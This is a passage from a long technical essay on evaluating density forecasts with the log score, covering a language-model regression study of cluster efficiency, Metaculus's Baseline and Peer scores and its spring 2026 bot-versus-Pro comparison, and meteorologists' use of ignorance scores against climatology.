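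The random split makes the test easier than real forecasting, because a test outcome can come from the same week as thousands of training outcomes. *Regression Language Models for Code* has since applied the same approach to programs, predicting their performance from their code.

### From digits to a density

The model generates its prediction one digit at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next digit. Song and Bahri (2025) show in *Decoding-based Regression* how these probabilities form a density. For a prediction between 0 and 1, the first decimal digit selects one of ten intervals of width 0.1, the second selects a tenth of that interval, and so on. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) describes the method as a histogram built in several steps.

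Suppose the model gives a 50% chance to a first digit of 3 and, after a 3, a 20% chance to a second digit of 7. The interval from 0.37 to 0.38 then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. Dividing this probability by the interval's width of 0.01 gives a density of 10, so the forecast's log score is ln 10 = 2.30 if the outcome falls in that interval.

Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the total log probability of the correct digits. Apart from the rounding term, that total is the log density at the outcome. The model is therefore a density forecaster trained to maximise its log score. Its predicted density can also have several peaks where that fits the data, and Akhauri and colleagues found that it did for some clusters.

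### The ceiling

Let X be the text that the forecaster reads and Y the outcome. For any particular text x, let p(y|x) be the true density of outcomes when the text reads exactly x. Its entropy, h(Y|X = x), measures how spread out the outcome remains for someone who knows x. The conditional entropy is the average of these entropies over all the texts that might occur:

h(Y|X) = average over x of h(Y|X = x)

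A forecaster who reads x states a density q(y|x). For that one text, the earlier split of the expected score into an entropy and a divergence applies as it stands:

expected log score given x = −h(Y|X = x) − D(p(·|x)‖q(·|x))

Now average both sides over the texts:

expected log score = −h(Y|X) − average divergence of q(·|x) from p(·|x)

A divergence is never negative, so no forecaster who sees only X can expect to score above −h(Y|X). A forecaster reaches this maximum only by stating p(y|x) for every text, except perhaps texts that have no chance of occurring. Any other forecaster's expected score is lower by their average divergence.

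Gressmann, Király and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic supervised learning*, derive a similar split for a wide class of proper scores and call the first term the irreducible error. (Their example for the log score prints the two densities in the divergence in the wrong order, which would swap the losses for halving and doubling the spread of a bell curve.)

The ceiling depends on the inputs. A full description's ceiling is at least as high as that of a shortened version, because a forecaster with the full text can ignore the extra part and make the same forecast. In the Borg study, the model's validation loss fell as it received more of each file, with little improvement beyond about 3,000 tokens. The time window alone helped substantially, because the load on a cluster follows daily and weekly cycles.

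### What an observed average can establish

The ceiling, −h(Y|X), is usually unknown because nobody knows p(y|x). But no forecaster's expected score can exceed it, so a forecaster's average score on outcomes it has not trained on estimates a lower bound on the ceiling. If a model averages 1.5 nats over many such outcomes, the ceiling must be about 1.5 nats or more, which means the conditional entropy is about −1.5 nats or less.

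Because of sampling error, a lucky forecaster's observed average can exceed the ceiling. When the scores are independent, the standard error of the average is the standard deviation of the individual scores divided by √n. For calibrated bell curves, that standard deviation is 0.71 nats, all of it from the z²/2 term. The standard error is then 0.07 nats for a test on 100 outcomes and 0.013 nats for a test on 2,800, which is a tenth of the smaller Borg datasets. Outcomes from the same cluster a few minutes apart are probably positively correlated, which would make the true error larger than the formula gives.

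### Three parts of a gain over uniform

Some of a forecaster's score comes from knowing how the outcome is distributed in general, before reading anything about the case at hand. The best forecast that ignores the inputs is the outcome's overall density p(y). This follows from propriety, and its expected score is −h(Y). Reading X raises the ceiling from −h(Y) to −h(Y|X), and the difference is the mutual information:

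I(X;Y) = h(Y) − h(Y|X)

Mutual information is the most the inputs can add to the expected score. It equals the average divergence of p(y) from p(y|x), so it is never negative, and it is zero only when the inputs and the outcome are independent. Gressmann and colleagues prove that some forecaster can beat the best forecast that ignores the inputs if and only if X and Y are dependent. Changing units shifts both entropies by the same amount, so the mutual information stays the same.

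On the unit range the uniform forecast scores 0. Substituting h(Y) − I(X;Y) for h(Y|X) in the formula for the expected score gives

expected gain over uniform = −h(Y) + I(X;Y) − average divergence

The first part is the gain from knowing the overall distribution, and it is never negative on the unit range. The second is the further gain available from the inputs, and the third is the loss from misusing the inputs or misjudging the overall distribution. On a range of width W, the first part becomes ln W − h(Y).

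Suppose an efficiency index between 0 and 1 follows a bell curve centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Cutting the curve off at 0 and 1 makes no visible difference, because each end is five standard deviations from the centre. A forecaster who knows only this has an expected gain of −ln 0.1 − 1.42 = 0.88 nats, and an effective width of 0.41.

Now give the forecaster a predictor that has a correlation of 0.9 with the index. If two quantities are jointly normal with correlation ρ, then knowing one of them leaves the other with a normal distribution whose standard deviation is √(1 − ρ²) times the original. The entropy therefore falls by the logarithm of that factor:

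I(X;Y) = −ln √(1 − ρ²) = −½ ln(1 − ρ²)

For ρ = 0.9 this is 0.83 nats, which raises the total gain to 1.71 nats. The standard deviation falls from 0.1 to 0.044 and the effective width from 0.41 to 0.18, since both are multiplied by √(1 − ρ²).

| Correlation | Mutual information (nats) | Factor on the width |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.995 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.87 |
| 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
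| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| 0.99 | 1.96 | 0.14 |

A correlation of 0.5 narrows the forecast by only 13%. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 adds more than going from 0 to 0.9.

The divergence can cancel nearly all of this. Halving the stated standard deviation would reduce the gain from 1.71 to 0.91, barely above the gain of a forecast that ignores the predictor.

The formula gives a rough estimate of the mutual information between predictions and outcomes in the Borg results. If the two were jointly normal, a rank correlation of 0.9 would correspond to an ordinary correlation of 0.91 and to 0.87 nats, and a rank correlation of 0.99 to about 2.0 nats. Several clusters have outcomes with more than one peak, though, so these estimates could be far from the true values. If only the outcome is normal, −½ ln(1 − ρ²) is a lower bound on the mutual information, because a normal density has the highest entropy of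 any density with a given variance.

Correlation also misses information about the spread. A cluster might have two equally likely regimes, which the inputs identify. In the steady regime its index is uniform between 0.45 and 0.55, and in the erratic one it is uniform between 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 in both, so the inputs explain none of the variance and don't change the best point prediction. Yet h(Y) is −0.63 and h(Y|X) is −1.15, so knowing the inputs can raise the expected log score by 0.53 nats.

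### The study's ratio

Akhauri and colleagues compared their model's log score with that of a model that sees no inputs. They reported the comparison as a ratio:

1 − NLL of the model / NLL of the null model

NLL stands for negative log-likelihood, which is the log score with its sign changed. The economist Daniel McFadden proposed the ratio in the 1970s for models of choices among separate options. The team has a sound reason for using it, since an NLL on its own has no reference point for good or bad, and the null model supplies one.

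For discrete outcomes, every log score is the logarithm of a probability, so it cannot be above zero. The ratio is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for a model no better than the null, so SAS's *Model Fit and Goodness-of-Fit Statistics* describes it as bounded by 0 and 1. Sribney's Stata note *Pseudo-R2 for tobit* explains that these bounds fail for densities because either log score can be positive, which can make the ratio negative or greater than 1.

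The example with a correlation of 0.9 shows how serious this problem can be. The table gives the same two forecasts, with and without the predictor, on five scales.

| Scale of the index | Log score without inputs | Log score with inputs | Difference | McFadden's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.88 | 1.71 | 0.83 | −0.94 |
| 0 to 5 | −0.73 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 1.14 |
| 0 to 10 | −1.42 | −0.59 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
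| 0 to 100 | −3.72 | −2.89 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| 0 to 1,000 | −6.02 | −5.19 | 0.83 | 0.14 |

The forecasts and outcomes are the same in every row. Changing the scale adds the same constant to both scores, which changes their ratio but cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so only the difference stays the same.

Veall and Zimmermann (1996), in *Pseudo-R2 Measures for Some Common Limited Dependent Variable Models*, call McFadden's measure invalid when the outcome is even partly continuous. They list another measure that remains valid. Written in terms of the average gain over the null model, it is

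1 − e^(−2 × gain)

This depends only on the difference. For jointly normal quantities it equals ρ², the share of variance explained, and in the example it is 0.81 on all five scales.

### Do the digits rescue it?

The Borg model assigns probabilities to strings of digits, so its log scores can't be positive. The ratio therefore can't exceed 1, and it stays above 0 as long as the model beats the null. Moving the decimal point doesn't distort the ratio, because the model writes the power of ten as a separate token.

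But the number of digits recorded now affects the result, as the unit did before. The study records four significant digits. Each additional unpredictable digit lowers both scores by ln 10, or 2.30 nats, and moves the ratio towards zero. A ratio of 1 would require the model to predict every recorded digit with certainty, including digits that are pure noise.

The step between recorded values also depends on how large a cluster's values are. With four digits, numbers above 1,000 are recorded as whole numbers, while numbers below 1,000 are recorded to tenths. Take two invented clusters that both have a standard deviation of 50 and inputs with a correlation of 0.9. The ratio is 0.16 for a cluster that averages 1,500 but 0.11 for one that averages 750, even though the inputs are equally informative for both. Recording values to four digits therefore prevents nonsensical ratios, but ratios still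 can't be compared cleanly between clusters.

Akhauri and colleagues report that the model explained less of the variance on some noisy clusters but had a higher ratio there. This could be due to information about spread, as in the two-regime example, or to differences in the recorded precision relative to the spread. Reporting the average gain in nats would have ruled out the second explanation.

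Log scores from different types of model can also be on different scales. Song and Bahri tested several types on 25 public datasets. A mixture of bell curves had positive log scores on four of them, whereas the histogram and the digit-writing models never did. On a dataset called TamiElectric, the mixture scored −0.01, the histogram −2.70 and one of the digit-writing models −0.69. A forecast that treats all values as equally likely would get almost the same scores: 0 as a density on a unit range, −2.77 as a histogram of 16 bins and −0.69 as an average per binary digit. All three models had probably learned that the outcome was close to uniform, in which case the gaps between their scores come from the scales, and ranking the models by these scores is a mistake. Dividing each interval's probability by its width would put all the scores on the density scale.

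### How good was the null model?

A gain over a null model measures mutual information only if the null model states the outcome's overall density. If it states some other density q₀, then

expected gain over the null = I(X;Y) − average divergence of the model + D(p(y)‖q₀)

A bad null model inflates both the gain and McFadden's ratio. The observed gain is therefore a lower bound on the mutual information only if the null is close to perfect.

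Akhauri and colleagues built their null model by training a randomly initialised copy of the network on 1,024 outcomes from the cluster, with an empty string as every input. The main model also received 1,024 examples from the cluster, but it had already learned what efficiency figures look like by training on many other clusters. The null model had to learn this from scratch. The team treats 500 to 3,000 as the achievable range, and four significant digits allow about 7,000 different numbers within it, or roughly seven for every training outcome.

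A plain histogram with so many bins would not work, because most bins would be empty. Song and Bahri found that digit-writing models perform much better than histograms when data are scarce, apparently because they tend to learn smooth shapes, so the null model may have been adequate. But the cluster study doesn't check it separately, which would have been easy to do with a smoothed histogram of the 22,000 or more training outcomes for each cluster.

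### An unpredictable outcome or a poor forecaster?

Two forecasters predict the earlier index, which has a standard deviation of 0.1. The first has useless inputs, states the overall distribution and averages 0.88 nats. The second has the predictor with a correlation of 0.9, but states half the right spread and averages 0.91 nats. The first is at the ceiling for its inputs and can't improve without new information. The second is 0.81 nats below its own ceiling and could reach it by doubling the stated spread. Their average scores are almost identical because the score combines conditional entropy and divergence into one sum, so it can't show how much comes from each.

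Calibration is the easiest thing to check next. About 5% of outcomes fall outside the first forecaster's 95% intervals, but about a third fall outside the second's. If widening the forecasts raises the score on new outcomes, the forecaster was responsible for that part of the shortfall. Good calibration doesn't prove that the forecaster had no shortfall, though, because someone who had the useful predictor and ignored it would be perfectly calibrated and still score only 0.88.

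If another forecaster scores better with the same inputs, that also proves the first could have done better, by at least the part of the gap that isn't sampling error. Failing to find a better forecaster is much weaker evidence that the first can't be improved. In the Borg study, larger models stopped improving at around 100 million parameters, but models that process the text in a separate component, called an encoder, did substantially better than models of about the same size without one. Someone who had tried only models without an encoder could have seen their scores level off and wrongly concluded that the data allowed no better forecast.

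Repeated outcomes for identical inputs come closest to measuring the ceiling. If engineers reran the simulated cluster many times from the same description, the spread of the results would show p(y|x), the best possible forecast. The descriptions in the study's data are so detailed that none repeats, and each new run would take up to 18 hours.

Researchers can know the ceiling on the score exactly if they generate the outcomes themselves. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) kept the real inputs of 13 public datasets and generated the outcomes from random functions plus noise of a known form. This let them calculate how much of a model's expected loss was irreducible and how much a better model could have avoided. They then tested 17 methods that try to report the two amounts separately. Most captured the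 uncertainty from limited data but missed systematic errors in the model's predictions.

The explanation a model generates for its uncertainty is therefore weak evidence. Akhauri and colleagues found that their model predicted wider distributions where its errors were larger, which helps in deciding when to run the slow simulation instead. But the same correlation would appear if every predicted spread were half what it should be.

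## Metaculus: a uniform baseline on a public forecasting platform

The null model in the Borg study used the overall distribution of outcomes in past data. Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast public events, often has no such data because many of its questions are about one-time events. A typical numerical question from 2026 was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus compares forecasts on such questions with a uniform distribution over the range given with the question.

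In November 2023, Metaculus introduced this comparison, called the Baseline score, along with the Peer score, which compares forecasters with each other. Both are rescaled log scores with a constant subtracted.

### Points, nats and widths

For a continuous question, Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the formula

Baseline score = 100 × [ln (density at the outcome) − ln (baseline)] / 2

The platform computes the density after rescaling the range to run from 0 to 1. If both ends of the range are closed, meaning that the outcome can't lie beyond them, the uniform baseline has a density of 1. If one end is open, the uniform forecast places 5% of its probability beyond that end, so its density inside the range is 0.95. With two open ends, the density is 0.9. When an outcome lands beyond an open end, the platform scores the probability that the forecaster placed there, since there is no density to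 score.

Metaculus chose the 2 in the formula, which has no theoretical meaning, so that continuous questions would have roughly the same average score as yes-or-no questions, where a forecaster who is certain and right earns 100 points. One nat therefore equals 50 points on a continuous question and 144 on a yes-or-no question. A score of +13 means a gain of 0.26 nats on a continuous question and 0.09 nats on a yes-or-no question.

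Dividing a continuous Baseline score by 50 converts it to nats, and the effective width formula then gives the width. If both ends of the range are open, the width must also be divided by 0.9, because the baseline has a lower density inside the range.

| Baseline score | Gain (nats) | Effective width, both ends closed | Effective width, both ends open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% of the range | 111% |
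| 13 | 0.26 | 77% | 86% |
| 50 | 1 | 37% | 41% |
| 100 | 2 | 14% | 15% |
| 150 | 3 | 5.0% | 5.5% |

Across all questions resolved up to November 2023, Metaculus reports an average continuous score of +13 and a median of +14. A forecaster would earn the average score by correctly ruling out about a quarter of a closed range and spreading probability evenly over the rest. The figure is three years old, and there are several reasons not to read it as a measure of how much forecasters knew.

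The best possible score is +183 and the worst is −230, because Metaculus restricts densities to between 0.01 and about 35. The best score is possible only when both ends of the range are open, where 50 × ln(35/0.9) = 183. With closed ends, the same density gives 178. The worst score is possible only with closed ends, where 50 × ln 0.01 = −230. One complete miss therefore cancels about 18 average scores. Computer programs can submit slightly higher densities. Metaculus divides the range into 200 cells and lets a program put up to 0.2 of the probability in any one of them, which is a density of 40. The narrowest bell curve anyone can submit therefore has a standard deviation of 1% of the range.

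### Averaging over time

The score on a forecaster's record is an average over the whole time the question was open. Each forecast counts for as long as it stands, and the score is 0 until the forecaster makes one. Someone who makes a single forecast halfway through, with a density worth 50 points, ends up with 25. Converting those 25 points to an effective width without accounting for the earlier zeros gives 61% of a closed range, though the forecast itself had a width of 37%.

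Scores are also 0 between an early resolution and the scheduled closing date. Metaculus explains why with the example of Alex, who has a 20% chance of being fired at a review this week and, failing that, a 5% chance of being fired at the end of the year. The honest forecast is 24% this week and 5% afterwards. If the average covered only the time before the question resolved, Alex would expect +36 points from forecasting honestly but +68 from forecasting 99% this week, because a firing this week would end the question with 99% as the only forecast. With the zeros included, Alex would expect +56 points from the honest forecast and +48 from the exaggerated one.

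There is a good reason for the zeros, but they pull average scores towards the baseline, especially on questions about dates, which often resolve early. Even without zeros, a forecaster may gain little for eleven months and a great deal in the last one, and the width calculated from the average score then describes neither period. Converting a score to a width works properly only for a spot score, which uses the forecast standing at one chosen moment. It is unclear whether the published average of +13 includes time-averaging. If it does, the forecasts behind it were narrower than 77% of the range.

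### Who decides where zero is?

In spring 2026 Metaculus asked for the average US price of regular gasoline in April, which turned out to be $4.103 per gallon. A forecaster who had stated a bell curve centred on $4.00 with a standard deviation of $0.30 would have given that outcome a density of 1.25 per dollar. The two question ranges that follow are invented.

| Range | Density on the unit range | Gain (nats) | Baseline score | Effective width |
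|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 to $5 | 2.5 | 0.92 | 46 | 40%, or $0.80 |
| $0 to $20 | 25 | 3.22 | 161 | 4%, or $0.80 |

The forecast and the price are the same in both rows. A range ten times wider adds ln 10 = 2.30 nats, or 115 points, to the score of any forecast that fits inside both ranges and stays within the density limits. The forecaster gets these points without knowing anything more about the price of gasoline, because the wider range only adds prices, such as $15, that everybody had already ruled out.

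The choice of range doesn't give forecasters a reason to misreport, because it adds the same constant to the score of every report they might make, but it does affect what an average gain means. Even excellent forecasters would have small gains if question writers drew their ranges tightly around the values that informed people considered plausible, and mediocre forecasters would have large gains if the ranges were much wider. An average of +13 partly measures how much forecasters knew beyond what the question writers had built into the range. The share of forecasts above zero, which Open Philanthropy counted, also depends on the ranges in this way. Metaculus acknowledges that the flat baseline is "pretty easy to beat" and regards this as an advantage, because it wanted a score that newcomers could raise steadily with effort.

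The last column of the table shows that the effective width in dollars is the same for both ranges, so a reader who knows the range can correct for its effect. This doesn't work for an average over questions about gasoline, elections and aircraft, because they have no common unit.

### Uniform on which scale?

Metaculus lets questions use a logarithmic scale for quantities that could plausibly be 10 or 1,000. Equal distances on this scale represent equal ratios, and the baseline is uniform in the logarithm. If the range is 1 to 1,000, the baseline puts a third of its probability between 1 and 10, a third between 10 and 100, and a third between 100 and 1,000. A baseline that is uniform on the linear scale puts 90% in the last band and less than 1% in the first. The two uniform baselines therefore imply very different expectations for an uninformed person.

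Suppose two forecasters predict the number of cases in an outbreak, on a closed range from 1 to 1,000. Ana spreads her probability evenly from 10 to 60, and Ben spreads his evenly from 10 to 210. The outcome is 20. Their Baseline scores, without the small adjustments that the platform makes to every density, are as follows.

| | Linear scale | Logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 149.7 | 50.8 |
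| Ben | 80.4 | −18.5 |
| Ana's lead | 69.3 | 69.3 |

Ben does far better than chance on the linear scale and worse than chance on the logarithmic one. Both forecasters score 99 points lower on the logarithmic scale because its baseline density at 20 is about seven times that of the linear baseline. If the outcome had been 500, any forecast with density there would have scored 62 points higher on the logarithmic scale than on the linear one. The effect of changing the scale therefore depends on the outcome, whereas widening a linear range adds the same amount to the score whatever the outcome.

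Ana's lead is the same on both scales for a general reason. Let u be the position on the new scale of a value x on the old one, and let the change of scale be smooth and always increasing. The probability in a small interval must stay the same, so

density at u = density at x × dx/du

The factor dx/du depends only on where the outcome lies, so its logarithm adds the same amount to both forecasters' scores and cancels when we subtract one from the other. Changing minutes to hours was the simplest case, with a factor of 60 everywhere. The difference between two forecasters' scores does not change under any smooth change of scale. A gain over "uniform" stays the same only if the baseline is converted to the new scale in the same way as the forecast.

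### The one per cent floor

Metaculus prevents scores of minus infinity by adding a uniform distribution of height 0.01 to every density. Taken literally, that would bring the total probability to 1.01. The code that Metaculus offers to programmers first shrinks the forecast to make room, so with closed ends

scored density = 0.99 × forecast density + 0.01

This is the same mixture that protected the train forecaster on the day of the breakdown. If q is the forecast density at the outcome, the mixture changes the log score by

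ln (0.99 + 0.01/q)

The score stays the same where q is 1, falls by up to 0.01 nats (half a Baseline point) where q is large, and rises from minus infinity to −4.61 nats where q is 0. A calibrated bell curve with a standard deviation of 5% of the range loses 0.006 nats, or 0.3 points, on average.

Metaculus says that the resulting score is proper. This is exactly true of the density that the platform scores, but not quite true of the density that the forecaster draws. By the proof for the log score, the expected score is highest when the scored density equals the forecaster's belief p. To bring that about, the forecaster would have to draw something slightly sharper than p, namely

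(p − 0.01) / 0.99

The cautious forecaster believes there is a 90% chance of an outcome between 0.4 and 0.6. If she draws 90%, the floor changes it to 89.3%. If she draws 90.7%, the floor changes it to 90%, and her expected score rises by 0.0003 nats, or about a hundredth of a point. That gain is too small to matter in practice, but it means the score isn't strictly proper in the forecast as drawn.

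The correction also fails when p is below 0.01 somewhere, as it is in the tails of most bell curves, because the forecaster would have to draw a negative density there. The best available choice is then to draw zero density in those places, which again gives only a tiny advantage.

Programs avoid at least part of the problem. Metaculus requires a submission to put a probability of at least 0.00005 in each of the 200 cells, which is a density of 0.01. If a program builds this floor into its own forecast, it can state exactly any belief that respects the limits, and it maximises its expected score by doing so. Influenza forecasters had a bigger problem when organisers cut off low scores after the fact.

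There is another protection that makes averages look a little better than they should. Metaculus rejects numerical forecasts from programs if they put almost no probability inside the range. Some of the weaker AI systems in its tournaments made such forecasts, and they escaped the terrible scores they had earned. (The website doesn't let people submit forecasts that bad either.)

### Porcupines

The upper limit on density turned out to matter more than the lower one. Metaculus runs tournaments for bots that use language models to research and forecast questions. In its report on the Spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus describes bot makers who noticed that some supposedly continuous questions could only have whole-number answers. Their bots put all the probability on the whole numbers. Metaculus calls the result a "porcupine distribution", after its many spikes.

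One such question asked how many commercial aircraft Airbus would report delivering in a month, on a range from 0 to 150. If density had no limit, a forecaster could earn an arbitrarily high score by putting narrow enough spikes on the whole numbers, as with the railway that records whole minutes.

On Metaculus the 200 cells set the limit. Each covers 0.75 of an aircraft, so 49 of them contain no whole number. A smooth forecast puts a quarter of its probability on values that cannot occur. Moving that probability to the cells that do contain a whole number multiplies the density at the outcome by 4/3, which adds 0.29 nats, or 14 Baseline points. That is slightly more than the average forecaster's published gain. On a range from 0 to 20, the cells would be 0.1 wide and the same change would add up to 115 points.

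This isn't possible on the gasoline question. Its prices have three decimals, so even a $2 range contains 2,000 possible answers, ten per cell, and a forecaster can't put spikes inside a cell.

A porcupine forecast honestly reflects the bot's correct belief that Airbus will deliver a whole number of aircraft. A proper score has to reward this belief when other forecasts leave it out, even though it is useless to anyone who wants to know about Airbus. Human forecasters also knew that the number would be whole, but they had to shape their curves by clicking on a screen, while the bots could submit any list of numbers.

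Metaculus dealt with the problem by converting the affected questions to a discrete type, intended for questions with at most 200 possible answers. On these, Metaculus scores the probability of the recorded value in place of a density. Compared with a uniform forecast over N possible values in the range, the gain is

ln P(outcome) − ln (1/N) = ln [N × P(outcome)]

A probability can't exceed 1, so the gain can't exceed ln N. Everyone now gets the credit for knowing that the answer is a whole number, and two forecasters' scores differ only if they gave the actual number of deliveries different probabilities. The floor and ceiling still apply. Each value must get a probability of at least 0.01/N, and by the rule in the programming guide, a question with 151 values allows at most 26% on any one of them, so someone who is 60% sure of the exact count can't enter that probability.

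### Peer and head-to-head scores

Forecasters who answer the same question share its range, scale and baseline, so comparing them with each other removes all three. The Peer score is the average difference between one forecaster's log score and each of the others':

Peer score = 100 × [ln q(y) − average of ln qᵢ(y) over the other forecasters]

An average of logarithms is the logarithm of a geometric mean, so the score also equals 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of q to the geometric mean of the other densities. In an example from Metaculus, three forecasters have log scores of −1, 1 and 2. The first trails the other two by 2 and 3 nats, an average difference of −2.5. The average difference is +0.5 for the second forecaster and +2 for the third. These average differences always sum to zero.

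Metaculus seems to halve Peer scores on continuous questions, as it does Baseline scores. If so, a difference of one nat is worth 50 points on these questions, not 100. The platform gives ±408 as the limits of the continuous Peer score, but with densities between 0.01 and 35, the formula would give limits twice as large, at ±816 (100 × ln 3,500).

A Peer score of zero means the average participant, so the score depends on who else took part. Metaculus reports that the Community Prediction, which combines all forecasters and gives recent forecasts more weight, has an average Peer score of 14.8 on the main site. The winner of the Spring 2026 bot tournament averaged 18.9, but its opponents were other bots, so the higher score doesn't show that it forecasts better than the Community Prediction. An older measure, the Relative score, used the median of the other forecasts as its zero. Metaculus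 replaced it partly because most people couldn't beat that median and found their negative scores demoralising.

A head-to-head score is a Peer score with only two participants, and it is the easiest to interpret. On a yes-or-no question that resolves Yes, it is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of one forecaster's probability to the other's. Forecasters whose densities have spikes keep their advantage in all of these comparisons, because the forecasts they are compared with have none.

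### Bots against professionals in spring 2026

Metaculus regularly compares its best bots with Pros, forecasters it selects for their record on the platform. The Spring 2026 tournament ran from January to April, with 173 bots and 297 scored questions. Ten Pros answered 99 of these questions, of which 63 were yes-or-no, 27 numeric and 9 multiple-choice. Metaculus chose the ten bots that did best on the remaining questions and combined their forecasts into a single team forecast. It also combined the Pros' forecasts into one. Choosing the bots on the 99 shared questions would have favoured those that had been lucky there.

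The bot team averaged −1.25 points against the Pros, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. At 100 points to the nat, this is a difference of 0.0125 nats, and e^(−0.0125) is 0.988, so the bots gave the outcome 1.2% less probability or density than the Pros did, as a geometric mean over the questions. The interval runs from 4.8% less to 2.4% more, so it's unclear which team was better. The interval excludes a gap as large as the one in the previous comparison, from the second quarter of 2025, when the bots scored −20.03 and so gave the outcome about 18% less.

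The scores by question type look like this:

| Question type | Bots' score, second quarter of 2025 | Bots' score, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no | −14.8 | −2.51 |
| Multiple-choice | −32.9 | −5.02 |
| Numeric | −23.2 | 3.47 |

Metaculus bases the last figure on 21 continuous questions. The other six numeric questions were presumably discrete. A lead of 3.47 points means the bots placed 3.5% more density on the outcome, or 7.2% more if continuous scores are halved. With 21 questions, a lead of either size could easily be luck, and Metaculus advises against giving these breakdowns much weight.

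Halving would also affect the overall result. The totals imply that the bots gained about 80 points on the 27 numeric questions and lost about 203 on the others. If all the numeric scores were halved, doubling them reduces the Pros' average lead from 0.0125 nats to about 0.0045 and changes the density ratio to 0.996. The two teams performed almost equally by either calculation.

Similar team scores don't show that individual bots forecast as well as individual Pros. When Metaculus ranked everyone individually on the shared questions, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot. The bot that did best on the qualifying questions scored −4.51 when it competed alone against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2.

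On numeric questions, the team forecast is the average of the members' densities. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so the team's log score is always at least the average of its members' scores. For example, if one bot places a density of 1 on the outcome and another places 9, their log scores are 0 and 2.20, an average of 1.10. The combined density is 5, which scores 1.61. The team can still score below its best member, and adding weak bots lowers the guaranteed minimum. Performance began to fall once the team had more than about ten bots.

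The Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, but the average scores were almost equal because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The difference in log scores depends on how much more probability one side placed on what happened, which is also what matters to the gambler in Roulston's casino.

Metaculus keeps a continuous ranking of individual AI models based on head-to-head score differences, with GPT-4o's score arbitrarily set to zero. Shortly before the Spring results, Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) put the best model about 16 points behind the Pros on this ranking and extrapolated that simple bots would overtake them around June 2027. Those bots each use one standard prompt, whereas the Spring team consisted mostly of systems that their makers had spent months improving, so this gap and the Spring gap measure different things. Metaculus (2026) has since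 announced a Summer 2026 tournament, but the Spring comparison appears to be the latest it has published.

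## Weather forecasts: climatology as the baseline, and the dispute with the CRPS

On Metaculus, a gain over the uniform baseline depends partly on the range the question writer chose. Weather forecasters can avoid this problem by measuring gains over climatology, the historical distribution of the same quantity at the same place, because they have decades of observations. Some meteorologists still doubt that the log score is the right one to use, and many of them use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which accounts for how far the forecast was from the outcome.

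### Ignorance at Heathrow

Roulston and Smith (2002) introduced the log score to meteorologists in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts Using Information Theory*. They called it "ignorance" and measured it in bits, with lower scores being better.

Roulston and Smith tested it on forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Each forecast was an ensemble, a set of 51 runs of the centre's atmospheric model from slightly different starting conditions. For almost two years from February 1999, they asked each day whether the temperature at London's Heathrow airport would be above or below average for the time of year. Someone without a forecast would give each answer a probability of 50% and score −0.69 nats, or one bit of ignorance.

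The forecast probability was roughly the share of members on each side of the average. Roulston and Smith added a fictitious 52nd member and split it equally between the two outcomes. If all 51 real members were above average, the forecast probability of an above-average outcome was 51.5/52, or 99%, and a miss scored −4.64 instead of minus infinity. They justified this with Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

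For forecasts up to three days ahead, the average ignorance was about 0.63 bits, which is a log score of −0.44. The gain over having no forecast was 0.37 bits, or 0.26 nats. The geometric mean of the probabilities the ensemble gave to the actual outcomes was 65%. A forecaster who was always 84% confident, and right 84% of the time, would have had the same score. Ignorance rose with lead time and reached one bit at nine days, so the ensemble gave some information about the temperature up to eight days ahead.

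### Measuring from climatology

The 50% baseline at Heathrow already included climatology, because the question was about the average for the time of year. For questions with more than two answers, Roulston and Smith likewise recommend choosing categories that are equally likely according to the historical record. Climatology then gives each category the same probability, so a gain over uniform is also a gain over climatology.

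For a density forecast, the two gains can be very different. Suppose that a town's daily maximum temperature varies around the average for the date with a standard deviation of 4 °C, and that over the whole year the standard deviation is 7 °C. A calibrated bell-curve forecast has a standard deviation of 2 °C and averages −2.11 nats. (These figures are invented.)

| Baseline | Its average log score | The forecast's gain over it |
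|---|---|---|
| Uniform from −20 to 50 °C | −4.25 | 2.14 |
| One bell curve for the whole year | −3.36 | 1.25 |
| A bell curve for each date | −2.81 | 0.69 |

Of the 2.14 nats gained over the uniform baseline, 0.88 come from knowing what temperatures the town usually has, 0.56 from knowing the date, and 0.69 from forecasting the weather. Widening the uniform range to −50 to 60 °C would add 0.45 nats to the first gain and leave the other two unchanged. If climatology is accurate, the expected gain over it is the mutual information between the forecaster's inputs and the outcome, minus the forecast's expected divergence from the true distribution given those inputs.

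In effective width, the forecast is half as wide as climatology, at 8.3 °C against 16.5 °C.

The gain depends on how climatology is defined. If the baseline ignores the date, forecasters get credit for knowing that July is warm, and a baseline based on old records may be too cold for the present climate. In this example, a baseline 1 °C too cold would add 0.03 nats to every forecaster's average gain.

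Meteorologists often divide the gain by the gain a perfect forecast would have made, and call the result a skill score. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, gives several reasons not to do this with the log score. A perfect density forecast would score infinity, so the ratio is uninformative. For a forecast over categories the ratio is finite, but no forecaster can achieve a perfect score because measurements of today's weather are imperfect. Readers also can't work out from the ratio how much more probability one forecaster placed on the outcome than another.

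Skill scores are also biased in small samples. In Wheatcroft's example, two sources of point forecasts are equally good, with the same spread of errors, so the true skill score is zero. But the skill score based on squared errors, when calculated from N forecasts, averages −2/(N − 2), which is −0.25 when N is 10. Simulations also showed a bias in the skill score based on the log score, which is also a ratio, but not in the difference between two average scores.

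### What a gambler would earn

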